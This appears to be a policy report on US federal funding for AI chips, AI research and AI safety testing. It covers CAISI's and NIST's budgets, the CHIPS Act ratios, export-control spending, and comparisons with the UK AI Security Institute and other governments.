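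The department has pledged over $1.3 billion to Genesis for FY2027 alone, about 50% more than all the AI R&D it reported in FY2025. Either military AI research is about to grow quickly, or the pledge covers more than NITRD counts as AI. The second explanation is plausible, because the official in charge of defence research described the department's contribution as investments "across AI, quantum computing, and biotechnology".

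### The $32 billion target

In May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators called for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. The group included Todd Young, who had helped draft the chip law. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel created by Congress, which had recommended in 2021 that spending reach that level by FY2026.

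Supporters of more spending often pointed to China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a think tank, warned in a white paper that the Chinese government was increasing its research spending, subsidising computing power and giving companies data to train their models.

Congress has not come close to the target. AI R&D funding outside the Defense Department rose from $3.1 billion in FY2024 to $3.3 billion in FY2025, about a tenth of what the senators wanted. The comparison is a little unfair because the senators' plan also covered AI testing and parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had authorized but not funded. But even if all $5 billion of the Genesis commitments were new, civilian and spent in a single year, the total would be about $8.3 billion, roughly a quarter of the target.

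The senators' plan was only a recommendation, and Congress never appropriated the $32 billion. The president's FY2026 request would have cut spending outside defence to $2.2 billion.

### How much of the research money is for safety?

Nobody can calculate the safety share from the published budgets. NITRD sorts AI research by agency and technical field, and "safety" isn't one of the fields. It also names six focus areas for AI research, but doesn't give an amount for any of them. One, the security and resilience of AI systems, includes "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", which means research into what is happening inside an AI model and into people's ability to direct and restrain it. But the same area also includes countering AI-driven cyberattacks and preventing data leaks. Another focus area covers standards and evaluation.

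Relabelling the budget tables would not entirely solve the problem, because a single project can serve several purposes. Research that helps a model recognise objects in bad weather could prevent a car crash or make a weapon more accurate. Agencies counted about $200 million of cybersecurity and privacy research as AI-related in FY2025. Some of that work may protect AI systems, and some may use AI to protect other computers. In NITRD's description of robotics research, safety mostly means physical safety, such as preventing robots from injuring people who work beside them.

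Programmes dedicated to AI safety are easier to identify, but they are small or have no published amount in NITRD's tables. In 2023, NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which supports research into ways of showing that AI systems will stay within safe limits. Its $20 million included money from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. The programme does not appear in NSF's summary of its AI plans for FY2027.

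DARPA's programmes have focused on deliberate attacks. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which developed defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems. SABER, which began in 2025, tests the security of AI used on the battlefield. NITRD reports DARPA's core AI research as a single sum, so its tables don't show how much went to either programme.

The Genesis Mission has not obviously added to this work. The White House's July announcement describes 18 scientific challenges, from drug discovery to the electricity grid. Three are about protecting the country from biological and nuclear threats, and none of the 18 is about making AI systems safer.

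Total federal spending on AI safety research can only be estimated within a very wide range, probably between $20 million and about $390 million a year. The low figure assumes that NSF spent its entire $20 million in one year, which would have been about 0.5% of federal AI R&D in FY2025. It is too low as an estimate of all safety research because it leaves out DARPA's programmes and relevant work funded by ordinary grants. The high figure is what security and resilience would receive if agencies divided their core AI spending evenly among the six focus areas. There is no evidence that they do, and much of that money would go to cybersecurity. The total also depends heavily on whether one counts all work on reliable AI or only research on dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

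## How much goes to AI standards, testing and safety evaluation in the United States?

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had a published budget of about $11 million in FY2026. That money came from the $56 million budget line for all of NIST's AI work. Most federal work on AI safety has no published budget of its own.

### CAISI's funding from 2023 to 2026

CAISI had no budget in FY2023 because the Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023, a month after FY2024 began. Congress set its $10 million limit in March 2024 and kept the same limit for FY2026, after a year of stopgap funding. The limit has never risen, even to cover inflation.

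Other agencies transferred $5.8 million to NIST's main research account in FY2025, but none of it was clearly for CAISI. The Justice Department sent $1.5 million for law-enforcement standards, and the General Services Administration sent $4.3 million for modernising IT.

The table shows NIST's whole AI budget line, including CAISI. The figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and dollar amounts are in millions. "Full-time equivalents" measure hours worked, so a full-time employee who joins halfway through the year counts as half.

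| | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money appropriated or requested | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Money committed or due to be committed | 38.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Posts | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 | 111 |

In FY2025 NIST committed only about three quarters of its AI money. It can carry unspent research funds into later years, so it planned to commit $70 million in FY2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. The AI line made up 6% of the research account's appropriation in FY2025, but 17% of the money the account carried forward. Something besides a shortage of appropriations was therefore holding back NIST's AI work that year. Unfilled posts may be part of the reason. The figures don't show whether the money was unspent at CAISI or elsewhere in NIST.

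### A minimum for NIST and a maximum for CAISI

For FY2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. CAISI's share is "up to" $10 million, less than a fifth of the total, so it is a mistake to describe the full $55 million as CAISI funding.

NIST's AI line had been $51 million the year before, so meeting the $55 million minimum meant adding at least $4 million. But the minimum doesn't guarantee CAISI any money, because NIST can meet it with any of its AI work. NIST would follow both instructions whether it gave CAISI the full $10 million and spent at least $45 million on other AI work, or gave CAISI nothing and spent at least $55 million on the rest.

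To limit how freely agencies can move money around, Congress's FY2026 instructions forbid them to cut any listed programme without the appropriations committees' approval, according to Federal Budget IQ. Agencies also had to submit spending plans within 45 days. These rules give less protection to a programme whose funding has only an upper limit, since an agency that spends $6 million out of "up to" $10 million can argue that it hasn't cut anything. A minimum for CAISI would remove that argument and wouldn't necessarily cost more.

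### What the administration wants for FY2027

The administration's FY2027 budget request would raise NIST's AI line to $73 million and give almost all of the increase to CAISI. It would raise CAISI's funding by $16 million, from $11 million to $27 million, and create 34 posts.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. The subjects NIST lists include cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the progress of AI around the world.

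Not all of this is safety work in the usual sense. NIST presents the expansion as a way to spread American AI abroad and secure the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". The $5 million for research and evaluations is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

Most of the new posts are for people who would build and run tests. They include five for AI research scientists, four for research engineers, five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. Only one post, an "AI standards architect", has standards in its title. Most of the technical posts have a salary of $143,913 or $169,279.

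Pay is less than a third of the requested increase, as NIST's breakdown shows.

| Use of the increase | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services | 2.7 |
| Equipment and its maintenance | 2.2 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
| Supplies, travel and other | 0.4 |

The breakdown has no separate line for computing, which could fall under equipment, services or utilities. The pay figure is lower than it would be in later years because NIST assumes the new posts will be vacant, on average, for a quarter of the first year. If every post were filled all year, salaries alone would rise from $3.7 million to $4.9 million.

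In return, NIST promises to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 instead of four, rising to 12 a year by 2029 instead of five. CAISI would receive about two and a half times as much money and at first publish twice as many reports. But counting reports is a crude way to measure value, because it leaves out tests whose results CAISI doesn't publish and treats a brief check of one model the same as months of work on another.

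### Why the figures disagree

NIST gives two totals for CAISI in FY2027. Its budget submission gives $27 million, which the House Science Committee repeats. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST's budget and policy directors, gives $28 million. It counts the whole $17 million increase in the AI line as CAISI funding, including $947,000 that the submission classes as an inflation adjustment.

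NIST's FY2026 figure for CAISI is similarly puzzling, since it was $11 million although Congress had set a limit of $10 million. The $11 million probably already includes the inflation adjustment. Adding the $0.947 million adjustment to $10 million gives roughly $11 million, and adding the requested $16.053 million brings the total to exactly $27 million. If so, the presentation counts the adjustment twice, and $27 million is the better figure. The rest of NIST's AI work would then get no increase, staying at $46 million.

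CAISI's existing budget is $11 million, and the part of the increase meant for rapid testing is also $11 million. The House Science Committee's briefing conflates the two when it describes the increase as including "a base of $11 million".

### A larger centre in a smaller agency

The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping local projects that Congress added for FY2026. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would still fall by 28%.

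The administration requests an increase for only one NIST programme, AI. Quantum research would fall from $90 million to $62 million, and biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million. Basic measurement science and calibration would lose $47 million. The administration would also abolish the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million network of centres that advise small manufacturers.

Gates and Szakal nevertheless list quantum and biotechnology among the investments that NIST would "protect". That is roughly true compared with FY2025, when quantum received the same $62 million and biotechnology received $41 million, but each would lose about a third of its FY2026 funding.

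The cuts could affect AI testing indirectly. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, evaluators need people who understand the laboratory work. NIST's biotechnology programme can provide only some of that expertise because it focuses mainly on manufacturing medicines and materials. The request keeps all 150 of the programme's posts, but the staff would have less to spend on contractors, grants and equipment. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme, which is closer to CAISI's work, would lose only $3 million of its $88 million.

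### The House and Senate bills

Before the House committee met, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter asking for more money for NIST and CAISI. Its 26 signatories included two universities, the software company Workday, a software trade association, and AI safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They argued that the government can't regulate AI effectively without well-defined standards and objective tests, and that NIST has the expertise and impartiality to develop them. They also appealed to American competitiveness and the president's AI plan. The letter didn't name a sum, and it described CAISI's $10 million as "allocated", although NIST was free to spend less.

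NIST's total funding rose by $690 million in FY2026, and ARI's earlier statement on that year's law welcomed "a major increase" for the agency. But local projects and building repairs account for all of the growth. Funding for NIST's laboratories, which includes the AI line, fell from $857 million to $844 million.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill by 32 votes to 28, three weeks after the letter (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) didn't release its draft until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The table compares both with the FY2026 law and the president's request, in millions of dollars. The first three columns use Gates and Szakal's figures. The Senate figure comes from that committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*,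 a summary by the Republican majority that gives only NIST's total.

| | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, including AI | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 | – |
| Local projects | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 | – |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | – |
| Buildings and repairs | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | – |
| NIST total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 | About 1,100 |

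The House bill would save the manufacturing network and fund some local projects, but give the laboratories slightly less than the president requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats point out that this amount is $119 million below the FY2026 level. NIST could still raise its AI budget line to $73 million under the bill, but its other laboratory programmes would then have about 17% less than in FY2026.

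The NIST section of the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) doesn't mention AI or CAISI. The FY2026 law didn't mention CAISI either, so the omission alone isn't a sign of opposition.

The Senate draft provides $81.1 billion for all the agencies it covers, compared with $77.3 billion in the House bill, but it isn't clear that NIST's laboratories would benefit. If the Senate's $1.1 billion for NIST excludes local projects, the agency's own programmes would get more than the $1.03 billion they receive in the House bill. If it includes as many local projects as the House bill, they would get considerably less. The Senate summary lists AI among several fields that NIST and NSF support but gives no amount for CAISI.

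The Senate text is also at an early stage. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) marked it as a draft for its own use "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The two chambers still have to agree on a final bill and a joint explanatory statement, which will show whether CAISI gets its increase and whether Congress sets a minimum this time. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a commentary by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes both the funding levels and the language protecting them as unsettled.

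### What the stopgap means for CAISI

Until Congress agrees, NIST is working under the stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), an August draft of that law, requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to keep existing work going. Its exceptions for the Commerce Department cover the 2030 census, weather satellites and broadband.

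The stopgap covers 72 days. CAISI's share is about $2 million at a rate of $10 million a year, and would be about $5.3 million at the requested $27 million. NIST may be able to use money left over from earlier years, but one-off savings are a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. Another stopgap, lasting until February or March, would keep CAISI on its old budget for about five months of FY2027. Even if Congress then approved the full increase, the centre would have little time to recruit 34 people and produce the additional reports that year.

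### The bills that would write CAISI into law

The executive branch created CAISI, and several bills would give it a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has made the most progress, with the committee approving it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the centre from FY2027 to FY2032, or $120 million in all, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

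That is twice the limit Congress set for FY2026, but $7 million less than the administration wants for FY2027 alone. Appropriators would still have to provide the money.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called its funding level "insufficient". He offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, arguing that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, but withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a vote in the full House. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right number.

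The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he too wanted more than $20 million, but that the committee should authorize the centre in a way that would not "undermine future progress on the bill". The $20 million therefore looks more like a compromise to keep the bill moving than an estimate of what CAISI needs. Obernolte's $100 million wasn't a firm estimate either.

NIST's request works out at about $470,000 for each new post, including contracts and equipment. At that rate, raising CAISI's budget from $27 million to $100 million would pay for roughly 150 more posts. The number could be much lower if the centre spent more on computing, which is a large expense in testing advanced models.

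Obernolte is also working on a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on CAISI. Roll Call reports that the proposal would also override many state AI laws, set safety rules for the most advanced models and monitor AI's effects on jobs. Linking CAISI to those issues could help the centre if supporters of the larger deal accept it as part of the package, but could also delay its legal status while Congress argues about state laws.

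At the June meeting, the House Science Committee approved at least five other bills that would give NIST AI-related work. NIST would develop guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI, test ways of documenting models, and support research on identifying where digital content comes from. It would also track flaws in AI systems and improve measurements of the energy and water that data centres use. Unless Congress funds these tasks separately, NIST would have to pay for them from the same money as its existing AI work.

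### NIST's other AI work, and testing elsewhere

About $45 million of NIST's AI budget line goes to work outside CAISI. NIST says this work aims to make measurements of AI systems' performance, reliability and security more consistent through research, guidelines, standards and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. If two hospitals measure a diagnostic system's accuracy differently, for instance, their results may not be comparable even if both are correct.

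The best-known product of this work is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023, before CAISI existed. It divides risk management into four functions. An organisation first decides who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"). It then identifies where a system will be used and whom it could harm ("map"), assesses those risks with tests and other evidence ("measure"), and decides what to do about them ("manage"). ARI's letter cites the framework's wide adoption as evidence that NIST can produce tools organisations will use voluntarily.

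Much of this belongs in safety infrastructure, but only some of it deals with the dangers that CAISI tests for, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. The same budget line can also fund research on whether an ordinary business system gives reliable answers.

NIST also spends money on AI outside its AI budget line. Its biotechnology programme applies AI to the design and production of biological products. NIST also expects to support a new institute, AI for Resilient Manufacturing, from its manufacturing programme's total budget of $37 million. These are mainly efforts to use AI in industry, so adding them to the AI line would make spending on standards and testing look larger than it is.

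Other agencies also test AI, as the Defense Department does through SABER, but the published totals for AI research don't list testing costs separately. Total federal spending on AI testing is therefore higher than CAISI's $11 million, by an unknown amount.

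## How large is the gap, and how far does it depend on the counting?

The full $52.7 billion of CHIPS money is 5,270 times CAISI's $10 million for FY2026, but this compares several years of chip funding with one year of funding for testing. The other rows of the table compare annual amounts.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All CHIPS money and one year of CAISI | $52.7bn ÷ $10m | 5,270 to 1 |
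| CHIPS money per year and CAISI | ($52.7bn ÷ 5) ÷ $10m | About 1,050 to 1 |
| CHIPS money per year and all of NIST's AI work | ($52.7bn ÷ 5) ÷ $55m | About 190 to 1 |
| Chip research per year and all of NIST's AI work | ($11bn ÷ 5) ÷ $55m | 40 to 1 |
| NSF's AI work and NIST's AI work, FY2027 requests | $655.2m ÷ $73m | About 9 to 1 |

The yearly averages use five years because all but $550 million of the CHIPS money became available between FY2022 and FY2026. Including FY2027 and dividing by six would lower 1,050 to about 880.

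CAISI's $10 million is a maximum, so the real ratio could be higher than 1,050 to 1. NIST's $55 million is a minimum, so the 190 to 1 ratio could be slightly too high. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the administration wants, the 1,050 to 1 ratio would fall to about 390 to 1.

The last row compares funding for AI research with funding for AI standards and testing, and excludes chips. In FY2025 the ratio was about 17 to 1 ($890 million for NSF against $51 million for NIST), although the NSF figure comes from a slightly different count. The gap would narrow in FY2027 because NIST would get more and NSF would get less. If NSF's AI funding stayed at $890 million, the FY2027 ratio would be 12 to 1. Counting all federal AI research funding ($4.2 billion) instead of only NSF's raises the FY2025 ratio to about 82 to 1.

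### Changing what counts as chip spending

The next table changes the chip side in four ways, one at a time, and keeps CAISI at $10 million a year.

| Chip spending counted | Yearly average | Ratio to CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS money as appropriated | $52.7bn ÷ 5 = $10.5bn | 1,050 to 1 |
| CHIPS money plus the tax credit | ($52.7bn + $22.1bn) ÷ 5 = $15.0bn | 1,500 to 1 |
| Factory awards for leading-edge chips only | $24bn ÷ 5 = $4.8bn | 480 to 1 |
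| Money paid out so far | $13.6bn ÷ 3.7 = $3.7bn | 370 to 1 |
| CHIPS money minus the value of the Intel shares | ($52.7bn − $24.4bn) ÷ 5 = $5.7bn | 570 to 1 |

The $22.1 billion for the tax credit is the Congressional Budget Office's 2022 estimate of the revenue lost by the end of FY2026, at the old 25% rate. Adding the credit's full estimated cost of about $39 billion to the CHIPS money, and dividing by one year of CAISI funding, would give a ratio of 9,190 to 1. But some of that cost falls as late as FY2034, so this ratio compares up to thirteen years of chip support with one year of testing.

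The $24 billion overestimates public funding for AI chips because it counts every leading-edge factory, but it also leaves out some work that is clearly for AI. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) describes two packaging projects, by Amkor and SK hynix, as serving AI. Adding their $850 million in direct funding would raise the ratio only to about 500 to 1. If half of the leading-edge factories' output went into AI systems, a share chosen only for illustration, the ratio would be 240 to 1.

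**Payments.** The $13.6 billion combines factory payments up to April 2026 with research spending up to July, both from GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). It covers about three years and eight months from the passage of the law. Without Intel's $7.9 billion, the ratio would be about 160 to 1. NIST doesn't publish CAISI's payments, so the ratio still uses CAISI's spending limit. Chip research shrinks even more on this measure. The $507 million spent by July comes to about $130 million a year, a little over twice NIST's minimum for AI, compared with 40 times when the count uses appropriations.

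The government can sell its Intel shares, whereas a grant is gone once paid, so subtracting the shares' market value gives a rough net cost. That cost depends heavily on the date. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the value of the government's 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. At the June price, the shares were worth more than all of the CHIPS money, so the net cost was negative and the ratio meaningless. Although Congress hadn't changed either budget, the ratio would have been about 160 to 1 on 15 July, when the shares were worth $44.6 billion, and 570 to 1 at the November price.

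Valuing the shares at the $8.9 billion the government paid for them gives a steadier ratio of about 880 to 1. This still assumes the government keeps the shares, and a judge is due to hear a case about the deal on 10 December (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*).

### The same agency, year by year

Chip funding varies widely from year to year, which averages hide. NIST's budget submission covers both the Commerce Department's chip programme and NIST's own AI work, so the two can be compared in the same year and at the same stage of spending. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The FY2025 amounts are actual, the FY2026 commitments are planned, and the FY2027 amounts are the administration's proposals.

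| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip money appropriated | 6,100 | 6,600 | 0 |
| NIST AI money appropriated or requested | 51 | 56 | 73 |
| **Ratio** | **120 to 1** | **118 to 1** | **0 to 1** |
| Chip money committed | 30,652 | 10,558 | 6,981 |
| NIST AI money committed | 38 | 70 | 73 |
| **Ratio** | **803 to 1** | **151 to 1** | **96 to 1** |

NIST would get more for AI than for chips in FY2027 if only appropriations are counted, but that leaves out another $7 billion that the Commerce Department plans to commit to chips that year from money it already has. The FY2025 ratio of 803 to 1 is just as unrepresentative, because the department signed most of its factory awards that year.

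The two budgets match most closely in measurement research. Part of the chip research fund pays for NIST's own work on measuring and testing chips, which resembles its work on AI. NIST committed $62 million to the chip work in FY2025 and planned $197 million for FY2026 and $125 million for FY2027. That is between 1.6 and 2.8 times what it commits to AI. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from subsidies to companies, and relatively little from a preference for chips in NIST's own laboratories.

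The gap is also much smaller when measured by staff. NIST had the equivalent of 505 full-time employees on the chip programme in FY2025 and 67 on AI, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. It expects to have 207 on chips and 111 on AI in FY2027, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. A few hundred officials can hand out tens of billions of dollars, while an AI testing office has to do most of its work with its own staff and contractors.

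### Changing what counts as safety spending

The ratio is far more sensitive to changes in safety funding than in chip funding, because the safety sums are so small. Adding $100 million to the yearly chip average would raise the ratio of 190 to 1 by about 1%. Adding the same amount to NIST's $55 million would cut it to 68 to 1.

Several programmes could arguably be counted. The table adds each one separately to NIST's AI minimum and compares the total with the chips average of $10.5 billion a year.

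| Added to NIST's $55m for AI | New total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $55m | 190 to 1 |
| NIST's cybersecurity and privacy work ($88m) | $143m | 74 to 1 |
| Export enforcement ($122m) | $177m | 60 to 1 |
| The whole Bureau of Industry and Security ($235m) | $290m | 36 to 1 |
| The high estimate for federal AI safety research ($390m) | $445m | 24 to 1 |

The high research estimate is very uncertain. The low estimate, $20 million, would give a ratio of 140 to 1. Including NIST's cybersecurity work, the whole bureau and the high research estimate would lower the ratio to about 14 to 1, but would count some of the money twice. Counting only leading-edge factory awards on the chip side would lower it further, to about 6 to 1, so chips still receive several times as much even when every doubtful case is counted in favour of a smaller gap.

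### Is export control a safety programme?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the largest borderline item with a definite budget. This Commerce Department agency decides which companies may export sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips, and investigates those that break the rules. According to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, its budget rose 25% to $235 million in FY2026. That is more than 23 times CAISI's limit.

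The administration wants to increase the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget again, to $450 million and 1,077 posts in FY2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The requested increase of $215 million is about 13 times the increase requested for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would provide $414.2 million.

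Most of the new money would go to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that his investigators had more cases than they could handle. He asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, the number of posts from 299 to 669, and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. As an example of the investigators' work, he described an indictment of three people accused of diverting servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia in a scheme worth billions of dollars.

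The case for counting this as safety is that advanced AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, so keeping chips from a hostile government limits the dangerous systems it can build. On this view, export agents and CAISI evaluators are working on the same problem. But supporters of the increase mostly make a different argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which also lobbied for more CAISI money, told appropriators that the bureau protects the country's "technological edge and national security". That argument is partly about competition, and an American lead in AI doesn't by itself make American systems safe. The bureau doesn't test whether a model sold in the United States would help someone make a weapon.

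Much of the bureau's work has little to do with AI. Kessler's request includes $20 million for investigations that can lead to tariffs on goods such as steel, lumber and medicines. Another office works to keep Chinese and other foreign-adversary software out of American cars. The bureau's budget roughly doubled between FY2013 and FY2024, with about 60% of the increase coming in FY2022 and FY2023. GAO found that the bureau used that money mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up the office that now deals with cars.

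Federal budget documents also classify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under defense and trade, not AI safety. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists $239 million of the FY2026 request under "Defense Related Activities". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* groups the bureau with the trade agencies.

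It makes most sense to leave the bureau out of safety infrastructure and show its budget separately. Adding its $450 million to NIST's $73 million in the FY2027 requests would shrink the gap with chips and also cut the ratio of NSF's AI work to safety from 9:1 to 1.25:1. A reader could then conclude that the government spends nearly as much on AI safety as on AI research at NSF, when most of the "safety" money would pay for customs-style investigations. Counting the bureau as chip policy would be just as defensible and would barely change the gap with chips, which would widen from 190:1 to 196:1.

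The bureau's fines create the same problem as the Intel shares. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The bureau imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, so it already appears to bring in more than it spends. But a few large cases can make up most of a year's penalties. One recent settlement, with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, was for $252 million. Fines could also fall if the new agents deter smugglers.

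### Why a ratio can't show that either sum is wrong

A ratio stays the same if both budgets double or halve, so it can't show whether either one is large enough. Very different decisions can also change it by the same amount. Congress could reduce the ratio from 1,050:1 to 100:1 by giving CAISI about $105 million a year, or by cutting chip spending by about 90%, which wouldn't fund any additional tests of AI models.

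Part of the gap reflects the high cost of chip factories. A new factory needs special buildings and expensive equipment, and can cost several billion dollars before it sells anything. GAO found that the median factory award covered 14.2% of the project's expected capital cost, with companies and other investors paying most of the rest.

Testing depends mostly on staff and computing. NIST's request for CAISI works out to roughly $470,000 a post ($16 million ÷ 34). At that rate, the $2.9 billion award for TSMC's first Arizona factory would pay for about 6,100 posts for a year. NIST is requesting 127 posts for all of its AI work in FY2027. CAISI could therefore grow to many times its present size and still cost much less than that award.

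AI testing doesn't always cost $470,000 a post. For FY2025, NIST (2024) requested $47.7 million and 44 posts for AI research, testing and standards, or almost $1.1 million a post. At that rate, CAISI's 34 new posts would cost about $37 million instead of $16 million. The export bureau's enforcement expansion, by comparison, comes to about $480,000 a post, although its agents do a very different job. Cost per post depends much more on what else an agency plans to buy than on pay, and longer tests of more capable models could raise CAISI's costs without adding staff.

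## How do other governments divide the money?

The British government gives its AI testing body about eight times as much as CAISI receives. Its chip budget is small, at less than twice what it spends on AI safety. Canada funded AI computing and a safety institute in one package, with 40 times as much for computing as for the institute. Japan, South Korea and China have large chip programmes, but there are no comparable budget figures for their safety bodies.

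The table gives totals in US dollars for the period shown. An empty cell means there is no comparable figure, not that the government spent nothing.

| Government | Chip support | Public AI research or computing | AI safety or testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $52.7bn, FY2022–FY2027 | $4.2bn, FY2025 | Up to $10m, FY2026 |
| United Kingdom | $1.3bn, 2023–2033 | $2.1bn, 2026–2030 | $80m a year to 2030, plus $161m over an unstated period |
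| Canada | None in the 2024 AI package | $1.5bn over five years from 2024 | $37m over five years from 2024 |
| European Union | $3.6bn from the EU budget, to 2027 | $10.8bn, 2021–2027, including national money | – |
| Japan | $65bn to FY2030, including AI | Included in the chip figure | – |
| South Korea | $23bn package, 2025, including loans | $7bn, proposed for 2026 | – |
| China | $47.5bn, capital of a fund set up in 2024 | – | – |

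This section converts pounds to US dollars at $1.34, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It converts Canadian dollars at 73.5 US cents, the rate in the South China Morning Post's *Trudeau unveils US$1.8 billion package*, and euros at $1.08, the average for 2023. The Asian figures use the rates at the time of each announcement. Exchange rates have moved since, but far too little to affect the comparison between countries.

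### The UK AI Security Institute's budget

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its budget was £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year, which began in April 2025. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. DSIT said this would maintain the institute's current operations, although the annual budget falls 9% from its 2025/26 level and then does not rise with inflation for three years.

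In October 2026 the government added to that plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes "an additional £120 million" for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, but does not specify over what period. The institute's new yearly budget therefore depends on how DSIT spreads the money across years.

| How DSIT spreads the £120 million | Institute's yearly budget | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
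|---|---|---|
| Not counted | £60m ($80m) | 8 |
| Over the four years to 2029/30 | £90m ($121m) | 12 |
| Over the three years from April 2027 | £100m ($134m) | 13 |
| All in one year | £180m ($241m) | 24, for that year only |

In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. That ratio matches the first row of the table, so it appears to leave out the new £120 million. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the administration wants, the British budget would still be three times as large without that new money. The American economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's, so as a share of national income Britain spends roughly 60 times as much on its institute as the United States budgets for CAISI.

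Britain also spends much more on AI testing relative to its measurement budget. The National Measurement System, which funds the British laboratories that do work like NIST's, has £131 million in 2026/27. The AI Security Institute's £60 million is almost half that amount. In the United States, CAISI's $10 million is about 1% of what Congress gives NIST's laboratories.

The institute can plan further ahead than CAISI. The government's 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 and their investment budgets, which cover research, up to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2026). Parliament still votes on the money every year, but the institute's managers know roughly what to expect, so they can offer a researcher a three-year contract without waiting to see whether a stopgap law will expire in December.

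The £60 million doesn't have strong legal protection. Parliament votes on broad totals for the whole department, not on the institute's budget. DSIT says its published figures are a guide, and that it may move money between years or take it from work that isn't delivering. CAISI's figure isn't in a statute either, but British ministers have published a four-year plan and then added to it.

### Alignment grants and the October package

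The institute also leads a grant programme for outside researchers, the Alignment Project. "Alignment" means making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million and partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The fund has since grown to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

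At least £5.6 million of that comes from OpenAI, and Microsoft and others also contributed, so the British public share is less than about £21 million. Adding the whole fund to the institute's budget would therefore overstate public spending. It could also count some money twice, because part of the British share may come out of the £60 million a year. The same double counting could occur with an earlier £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government opened in March 2025 for research on misuse of AI and on protecting critical systems from failure.

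The October 2026 Budget contained much larger sums under the heading of AI security. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) put the whole AI package at more than £700 million, including support for British companies. The security items follow.

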